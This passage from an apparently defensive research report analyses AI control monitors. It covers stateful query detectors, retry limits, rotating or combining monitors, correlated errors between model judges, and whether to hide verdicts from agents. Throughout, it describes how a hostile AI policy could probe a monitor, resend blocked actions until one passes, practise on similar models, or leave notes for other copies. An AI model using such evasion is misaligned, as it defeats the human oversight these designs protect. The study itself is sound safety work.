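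The detector converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike to a person get similar lists. It then measures the average distance between a new picture and the 50 most similar ones in the user's history, and flags the new picture if that average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the false alarm rate would be 0.1% if someone submitted the classifier's whole training set in random order.

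The researchers tested two standard attacks. Both always succeeded eventually, but one set off an average of 288 alarms per success and the other 6,377. If the service cancelled an account after each alarm, an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to get one picture misclassified.

The two attacks used about 14,700 and 325,000 queries on average, and the detector raised one alarm for every 51 queries in both cases. This is almost exactly its maximum rate, because it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and clears the user's history after each alarm. It caught the attacks at nearly every opportunity, but the attacker still got answers to most queries. If the attacker can easily open new accounts, the alarms do little to stop the search.

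In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed a detector that compares each picture with those from all accounts, keeps its record after an alarm, and refuses to answer any query it flags. They tested it on five attacks and four image collections, and it detected every attack before the attack succeeded. For four of the attacks, the first alarm came after an average of 2 to 7 queries, and the detector flagged at least 95% of each attack's queries. The fifth attack took 19 to 48 queries to detect. The false alarm rate stayed below 0.1%.

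No attack succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries, although some would not have finished by then even without a defence. Li and colleagues could compare Blacklight with an older detector on only one image collection, where attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the older detector. Blacklight did better because it refused most of the queries the attacker needed to learn from. A monitoring system that blocks one action and then keeps no record of it is more like the older detector.

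Neither detector can catch an attacker who practises on a similar model elsewhere and submits only the finished result.

### Honest repetition

These detectors work well only if honest users rarely repeat themselves. AI agents often do, for example when they rerun a test after each edit or retry a failed download.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on what a detector can catch at a given false-alarm rate. In a simplified version of their argument, the detector treats two queries as similar if the distance between them is at most τ. Let f be the share of pairs of honest queries that it wrongly treats as similar. The remaining share, 1 − f, lies more than τ apart, so the average distance M between honest queries must be at least (1 − f)τ. This gives

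τ ≤ M / (1 − f).

If honest queries are 10 units apart on average and f is 1%, the threshold can be at most about 10.1. The detector would miss attempts further apart than that. The limit is lower when honest queries are more alike, and it matters more when the attacker's attempts vary more. Hooda and colleagues also tested two detectors on collections of up to a million pictures, and catching more attack queries always meant flagging more honest ones.

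The same trade-off arises when an agent retries a failing task. Suppose a well-behaved agent keeps changing a command slightly until it works, and each attempt has a 50% chance of working. The chance that it needs at least n attempts is 0.5^(n − 1). A hostile agent makes similar attempts to get a harmful action past the monitor, and each has a 2% chance of working. The system stops either agent at its n-th similar attempt.

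| The system stops the agent at | Honest tasks interrupted | Chance that the hostile agent succeeds first |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd similar attempt | 25% | 4% |
| 5th | 6% | 8% |
| 10th | 0.2% | 17% |
| 20th | 0.0002% | 32% |

A developer could reduce the interruptions by counting only the attempts that the monitor blocks, since it allows most ordinary retries. But if the monitor wrongly blocks a legitimate command, it will probably block similar ones too, so an honest agent that keeps trying would look like an attacker.

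Harmless but repetitive queries also caused most of Blacklight's false alarms in a later test. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with 7,000 harmless pictures, including 2,000 stills from camera footage. On average, Blacklight wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless pictures on one image collection and 42% on another. Tuning it for accuracy removed the false alarms, but its detection rate fell from 97% to 67% on the first collection and from 91% to 54% on the second. A false-alarm rate measured on unrelated pictures is therefore a poor guide to the rate on repetitive traffic.

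Lee and colleagues propose an improved detector that adds a second check. It first finds groups of similar pictures, then flags only the groups in which the classifier's confidence drifts. Confidence tends to drift during an attack because the attacker chooses each picture in response to earlier answers, but it shows no such trend for camera stills. The detector caught almost all the attack queries. It wrongly flagged none of the harmless pictures in one collection and 6% in the other.

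A log of an agent's actions could similarly track how suspicious the monitor finds each of a series of similar attempts. Steadily falling suspicion might mean that the agent is learning what gets past the monitor. However, an honest agent that receives a reason for each block and looks for a safer route would produce the same pattern. This pattern would therefore be much weaker evidence of an attack if the monitor explains its verdicts.

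The improved detector needed an average of up to 20 queries to identify an attack on one collection and up to 45 on the other. Attacks on image classifiers often need thousands of queries, so this is early. But if a monitor passes 2% of harmful attempts, an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding within 45 independent attempts. A record of similar attempts is therefore most useful when the monitor is already so hard to fool that the attacker needs a long search.

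### From pictures to text and actions

Similarity is harder to define for text. An attacker can reword a request completely without changing its meaning, and changing one word in a command can make it delete a company's main database instead of a test folder. Honest users of language models also often send similar requests, so a group of similar requests is not suspicious in itself.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a record of text queries in a setting close to AI monitoring. A language model allowed or blocked each request, and the attacker saw only that verdict. The system also grouped requests from all users by meaning. Once a group had five requests, a second model read a sample of them together. If that model judged the group harmful, the system blocked every later request that fell into it.

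Without the record, two automated attacks got 77% and 80% of 35 harmful requests past the model. With the record, their success rates fell to 0% and 9%, even though the attacks could make up to 250,000 and 9,600 queries per request. Once the system blocked a group, the attacker received only blocks and could no longer learn from the verdicts.

Keeping the record also increased wrongful blocks from 0.35% to 3.5% of harmless requests. At those rates, an honest agent would go from one wrongful block in about 286 actions to one in about 29. Sabolić and colleagues measured this on public chat data, and agents may well repeat themselves more than people in a chat do. They had not tuned the second model to reduce false alarms, so a developer might achieve a better balance.

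Attackers who adapt to these defences have beaten both this record and earlier ones for pictures. Detectors seem to work better when they examine a whole series of queries instead of looking for the closest match. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a detector for pictures in *Query Provenance Analysis*. An adapted attack succeeded against it 4% of the time, compared with 78% and 88% against two older detectors. The new detector's false-alarm rate was 0.04%.

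A defence that logs an agent's actions could compare them by what they affect as well as by how they are worded. A policy can rename a script or rewrite a command, but if it is trying to reach a particular database, its attempts will keep targeting that database. This comparison would help much less if many different harmful actions served the policy's purpose, because its attempts would not have to be similar.

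### Attempts spread over many copies

A record of one session also misses an attack that continues in other sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies cyberattacks divided among agents on many accounts so that each agent's part looks harmless. In the paper's system, an ordinary monitor scores each agent's context separately. The system then uses a shared record to group similar contexts from all accounts. Another model reviews a group only if one score is high or several moderate scores accumulate. About 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

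The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, keeping a record of queries raised the share of attacks caught from 75% to 81–87%, at similar false-alarm rates of 2% to 3%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 66%, while an ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate, about 1.5%, caught 55%. At that rate, a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations would produce about 400 false alarms.

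Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the system. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off. Brown and colleagues had not designed the system to catch repeated jailbreak attempts, but it did so because attackers reused variants of the same attempt under different accounts.

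In an earlier version of the shared record, ambiguous cases stayed in memory too long and caused many false alarms. The researchers then removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious cases.

A developer monitoring its own agents can record which policy each copy runs on and add up the alarms from all the copies. This is harder for a company that serves the public, because an outside attacker can open new accounts and the company may not know that they belong to the same attacker.

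### Separating judgement from record-keeping

The systems for text and agents suggest a way to detect repeated probing without giving the monitor a memory. The monitor judges each action without seeing earlier ones, and separate software records the action, the verdict and the agent that took it. This software also counts alarms, groups similar attempts and alerts people when the number of alarms or the size of a group passes a limit. The monitor never reads the log, so a long exchange cannot gradually change its standards.

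The essay and peer-preservation experiments support hiding the history from the monitor, although some models are easier to persuade when they can't see their earlier decision.

The monitor still needs to know what the user has permitted, which a developer could supply from the user's own messages. Even then, the monitor might approve a series of steps that are harmful only in combination. Whoever reviews the log would have to notice this.

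If a model reviews the log, an agent may be able to mislead it too, especially if the log includes text that the agent wrote. People are a useful further check, but repeated requests can wear them down. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the log-in guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes "authentication fatigue" attacks, in which an attacker sends someone many approval requests until the person accepts one to make them stop. NIST therefore no longer accepts a method in which the user only compares two codes and approves. The user must transfer a code from one device to the other, which requires attention. A developer could similarly ask reviewers to write down what an action would do before they approve it.

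Alerting people instead of blocking every similar action also makes false alarms less disruptive. If the record wrongly flagged 3.5% of 10,000 actions, reviewers would get 350 alerts, but they could handle similar ones together, and honest agents could keep working. A harmful action might go ahead before anyone looked at the alert, so a developer could reserve automatic blocking for irreversible actions.

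### Limits on failed log-ins

Log-in systems have long checked each password in the same way, however many wrong guesses came before, and used a separate count of failures to decide when to block further attempts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator, such as a password or code generator, on one account. The system must then disable that authenticator until the user registers it again.

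NIST chose a limit of 100 failed log-ins to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring a locked account. An attacker with 100 different guesses at a fixed six-digit code has a 0.01% chance of finding it. A developer whose monitor passes 2% of harmful attempts could allow only five independent attempts to keep the chance of a success below 10%. The right limit therefore depends on how hard the monitor is to fool, and one taken from log-ins would be far too high.

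Fingerprint and face recognition are closer to AI monitoring because they sometimes accept the wrong person and reject the right one. NIST requires a false-match rate of at most one in 10,000 and recommends that the system reject the right person less than 5% of the time. After five consecutive failures, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, and after 50 it must stop accepting that method. For systems with tested protection against fakes, these limits rise to ten and 100.

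At the maximum false-match rate, fifty independent attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one success. But that rate applies to impostors who don't try to imitate the user, just as a monitor's miss rate on ordinary traffic leaves out deliberate attacks. NIST cites this limitation as one reason it accepts biometrics only together with a physical device. Developers have a similar reason to combine a monitor with restrictions that don't depend on the monitor's judgement, such as limits on which files an agent can reach.

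Strict limits can also harm honest users, because anyone can lock somebody else's account by entering enough wrong passwords. NIST suggests waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as failures approach the limit. A related NIST requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, lets organisations lock the account temporarily, delay the next attempt, notify an administrator or keep the account locked until an administrator releases it. Most automatic lockouts are temporary, to avoid shutting out legitimate users. A delay would deter an AI agent less than a person, but it would give staff time to look at the log.

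NIST recommends resetting the count of failed log-ins after a successful one, because the user has then proved who they are. This rule fits agents poorly, because an agent gives no such proof when the monitor approves a harmless action. A limit on consecutive blocks therefore needs a second limit on total blocks, as in auto mode, which had limits of three blocks in a row and twenty in a session.

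Under another rule, a system that sends a user a new one-time code must not reset the count of failed attempts. A developer could likewise carry an agent's count over to new sessions and to other copies of the same policy. Otherwise 1,200 agents, the number in the ExploitGym incident, each allowed twenty blocks, could fail 24,000 times before the last one reached its limit.

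## Evidence on rotating the monitor and withholding its verdicts

Rotating monitors helps against repeated probing only if an action that gets past one monitor usually fails against the next. Withholding verdicts should make it harder for the policy to find an action that gets past a monitor. The evidence on rotation comes from jailbreak tests, panels of model judges and experiments with people who could take bribes. The case for withholding verdicts is based more on reasoning than on experiments.

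### Inputs that work on a second model

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how often jailbreaks written for one model work on another. They used 13 attack methods to write inputs for four models, then sent those inputs to three other models. Depending on the method, an average of 3.7% to 43.4% of the inputs worked on the new model. The unweighted average across the 13 methods is about 22%.

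The median method kept 62% of its original success rate on the new model. Three methods worked better on the new model, with success rates 1.3 to 2.6 times their original ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the original model was sometimes better protected, so an input that failed against it could still work on a weaker one. A developer who adds a weaker monitor to a rotation could therefore let through actions that the stronger monitor would have blocked.

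These averages include inputs that failed on the original model. How well rotation works depends on the chance that an input that has beaten one monitor also beats the next, which is probably higher than the averages.

The methods carried over between models better than the individual inputs did. Xu and colleagues used each method against ten models and measured how concentrated its successes were by summing the squares of each model's share of them. This index is 0.1 if a method works equally well on all ten models and 1 if it works on only one. All 13 methods scored between 0.11 and 0.16, which corresponds to equal success on six to nine models. A policy facing a new monitor might have to reword its attempt, but it could often keep the same approach.

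There were large exceptions. One method succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests against six of the models and on at most 5% against the other four. Rotating between one model from each group would have been very effective against this method. The models were released between 2023 and 2025, and the attacks sought harmful text rather than an "allow" verdict.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A monitor can also approve a bad action by mistake, without being jailbroken. Replacing the monitor doesn't help if the new one makes the same mistakes.

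*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time. A developer who buys monitors from two companies might therefore get two nearly identical monitors.

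Two accurate models often agree simply because each is usually right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues corrected for this chance agreement in a study of 130 models, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), and still found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes.

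Goel and colleagues also found that model judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct against 41%). So a monitor that resembles the policy may overlook the policy's honest mistakes as well. The study used questions with known answers, and the correlation it found doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

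A monitor has only two possible verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong about an action always give the same verdict. Their errors can differ only in which actions they get wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured whether errors coincide for judges that had to pick the better of two answers, using a correlation that is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err together.

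GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of answers correctly. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated in this test. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google.

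Differences in ability mattered much more. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07. But the small models were right on just 66% of the pairs, so the developer would gain independence but lose a lot of accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small ones, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

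Other evidence suggests more strongly that models from the same family make similar errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge set-ups to check product data and found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern on one of their datasets but not on their main one. Choosing a monitor from another family is a reasonable precaution, but the developer should still measure whether its errors differ.

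Adding more monitors soon stops helping. A standard formula converts n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

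Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included questions on which people were divided. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings, though a monitor also faces ambiguous cases.

### Two monitors that each miss 10%

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same actions, both miss 10%. For a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that both miss is

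m² + ρm(1 − m).

The table applies this formula to the correlations found in the studies of judges. Those judges had other tasks, so the results are only an illustration.

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| 0.07 (frontier judge and small open judge) | 1.6% | 18.4% |
| 0.34 (judges from different families) | 4.1% | 15.9% |
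| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% | 10% |

If the developer requires both monitors to allow an action, a bad action gets through only if both miss it. With rotation, only one monitor judges each action. Each monitor misses 10% of bad actions, so rotating between them doesn't lower the miss rate on a first attempt.

Careless rotation can make matters worse. A single monitor with deterministic verdicts will keep blocking the same action however often the policy resends it. If a different monitor might review the next attempt, the policy can resend a blocked action until a monitor misses it. It then succeeds with every action that at least one monitor misses, which is 19% for two independent monitors and 41% for five. The surrounding software could prevent this by recording blocked actions and continuing to block them whichever monitor is in use.

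Once the policy has got a harmful action past the monitor, rotation limits how long it can exploit that weakness. A deterministic monitor that has passed a harmful action once will pass it every time. A second monitor that errs independently would pass it 10% of the time, and one whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first monitor's would pass it about 60% of the time. Rotation therefore helps if the policy needs many harmful actions to reach its aim, but not if one is enough.

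Requiring agreement protects against the first harmful action too, but every monitor has to review every action, and their false alarms add up. Two monitors that each flag 0.4% of harmless actions could together flag up to 0.8%. A small model that is wrong a third of the time would block far too much honest work if it had a veto, even though its errors are the most independent.

Even the 1% in the example could understate the danger, because a policy that searches for weaknesses would look for actions that both monitors miss. The description-length bound, which limits what a policy can learn about a randomly drawn monitor, helps only if the developer has many monitors with different weaknesses to draw from.

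### Rotation and bribery

When used against collusion, rotation is meant to end a relationship before the two sides can exchange favours. Abbink tested this in a laboratory at the University of Bonn in *Staff Rotation* (1999), which appeared in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

One participant played a firm and another a public official, but the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official up to nine units of money, and the official received three times any amount accepted. The official then chose between an honest decision and a harmful one, which gave the firm 20 units more, cost the official six and took three from each of the 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

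Some pairs of firms and officials stayed together for all 30 rounds. In the rotation version, a computer matched them at random every round. With rotation, the average offer fell from 2.93 units to 1.65, and the share of rounds with a harmful decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Officials who accepted a bribe also returned the favour less often.

Rotation did not eliminate corruption, even though a firm could not tell which official it was dealing with. The computer drew partners from groups of only three firms and three officials, so players often met again without knowing it. Abbink notes that the experiment left out the costs of rotation, such as training staff for new posts.

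Later experiments broadly agree. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) found that rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes but did reduce how many officials accepted them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers.

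*Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with a polluting firm, a verifier who checked its report and an official who could check again. Firms and verifiers became significantly more honest when the researchers rotated everyone, but not when they rotated only the verifiers or only the officials. The tests of partial rotation had fewer participants, so they could have missed a smaller effect. By analogy, a developer with several layers of monitoring might have to rotate more than the first layer.

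### Auditors who depend on the firms they check

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied real inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. Independent measurements showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost to take, so some auditors probably skipped some of them.

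The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent inspectors repeated 20% of the measurements without notice, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

Some auditors worked for plants in both halves of the experiment at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so their honesty depended partly on the arrangement. Duflo and colleagues changed all four elements together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment contributed. However, the old system already barred an audit firm from checking the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reporting was still widespread while the plants chose and paid their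 auditors.

Evidence on rotating financial auditors is mixed. Supporters argue that a new auditor brings a fresh view and has less reason to please the client. Opponents argue that a newcomer doesn't know the business and may miss errors that an experienced auditor would catch. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies published from 2000 to 2022. Favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced until 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since. The results depended on the country's rules, the research method and whether the whole audit firm or only the partner in charge had to change.

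Studies disagree on whether changing the audit firm helps. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, found no added benefit from changing the firm once they had accounted for changes of partner. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found that a new firm brought a fresh view of the main risks in European audits, while a new partner seemed to have limited influence.

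Governments have also been divided over requiring companies to rotate audit firms. According to Florio, the European Union has required large and publicly important companies to do so since 2016, normally at least every ten years. South Korea introduced firm rotation in 2006 and dropped it in 2010. A small market also limits the choice of replacements. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) reports that the number of European audit firms has fallen significantly and that the market remains concentrated.

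### How far the comparison with people holds

Abbink's officials behaved better because they could not expect a later reward from the same firm. A stateless monitor is already in that position, so clearing a monitor's memory has much of the effect that rotation has with people, without requiring a second model.

The conflict of interest in Gujarat is also largely absent from AI monitoring. The policy doesn't hire or pay its monitor, and the developer decides which monitor reviews which action. But the policy could recreate part of the problem if it can resend blocked actions to different monitors, as a plant might look for a lenient auditor.

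Rotating monitors also has different drawbacks from rotating auditors. A new auditor needs time to learn about the client, but a stateless monitor accumulates no knowledge that would be lost in a switch. The developer's main burden is testing, because each monitor has its own miss rate, false-alarm rate and preferred instructions. A rotation is only as good as the average of its members. If four monitors miss 10% of bad actions and a fifth misses 40%, choosing among them at random misses 16%.

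The Gujarat experiment's unannounced inspections apply most directly to AI monitoring. Auditors knew that inspectors would repeat 20% of the measurements but not which ones. A developer could likewise have people or a slower, more thorough system recheck a random 20% of the actions that the monitor allows. If the recheck always recognised a harmful action, a policy that got ten harmful actions past the monitor would have only an 11% chance of escaping the recheck on all ten. With a single harmful action, its chance of escaping would be 80%, so rechecks protect much less against one decisive act.

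### The price of keeping verdicts secret

Blocking an action reveals the monitor's verdict to the agent. The developer could disguise the block as a technical fault, but an honest agent would then waste time trying to fix something that isn't broken. To truly hide the verdict, the developer must delay it, combine many verdicts into one, or let the action go ahead and record the alarm silently.

If the system holds each action until a delayed verdict arrives, honest work slows down. An agent often needs the result of one command before it can choose the next, so a wait of one minute per command would add more than 16 hours to a task with 1,000 commands. If the system instead lets each action run while it waits for the verdict, a harmful action can do its damage before the verdict arrives.

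Batching gives the policy one verdict on a whole group of actions. With batches of 50, a task of 1,000 actions would produce 20 verdicts instead of 1,000. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 18% of entirely harmless batches would contain at least one false alarm. An honest agent would then have to redo or re-examine 50 actions without knowing which one caused the alarm. Telling it which action was flagged would save that work but reveal much of the information that batching is meant to hide.

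Batching is much less disruptive when the work has no outside effect until somebody accepts it. A programming agent can edit a separate copy of a project all day, and the monitor can review the complete set of changes before they reach the original. This wouldn't work for sending emails or deleting records on a live system.

With silent logging, false alarms don't interrupt an honest agent, although 10,000 harmless actions would still give staff about 40 alerts to check. When an alarm is correct, the harm done depends on how quickly staff respond. Their response can also reveal the verdict, because a policy whose session ends minutes after a harmful action can guess why, and it may already have left a note for other copies. If staff always responded within a day, the policy could also infer from two days without a response that its action had passed. Waiting a random time before responding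 would make the timing less informative, but the policy could do more harm in the meantime.

A developer could also combine these methods by having the monitor block only irreversible actions and silently log doubtful actions that staff can undo. The policy would then learn the monitor's verdicts only on irreversible actions.

### Who benefits from an explanation

An explanation of the monitor's verdict helps an honest agent find a safer route, as in auto mode. Without one, the agent may give up on a legitimate task or try random variations, which looks like probing. The explanation may also show the user that the agent only needs a permission the user can grant. Developers need explanations to find out why a monitor raises false alarms.

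Only one of these three has to receive the explanation through the agent. The developer could send the full explanation to the user and the log, and give the agent only a short standard message. This is harder in unattended runs, where nobody is present to read the explanation and help.

Another option is to explain the rules to the AI in advance, which greatly reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox in Anthropic's tests. The AI can learn from these rules what the monitor should flag, but not where the monitor makes mistakes. A detailed explanation of a verdict may reveal both.

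### Practice on a similar model

Secrecy may not protect a monitor from a policy that has practised on a similar model. In transfer tests by Xu and colleagues, which resemble this situation, about 22% of the inputs that attack methods generated for one model worked on another.

Some attacks need no practice on any target. Xu and colleagues catalogue 34 jailbreak methods, ten of which require no feedback from the model under attack. They tested five of those, which succeeded on an average of 40% of requests across the ten models. The eight tested methods that do use feedback averaged 47%. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of feedback, but an attacker who sees no verdicts could clearly still succeed often.

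A developer can make it harder for a policy to practise against the monitor by keeping the monitor's identity secret or by training a private version that nobody outside the company can use. But frontier models share errors, so a capable policy could still use its own judgement, or that of another strong model, as a rough guide to what the monitor will miss. A small open model would be harder to predict, since its errors have little in common with those of frontier models. However, anyone can download such a model, so a policy that knew or guessed which one the developer used could practise on an exact copy.
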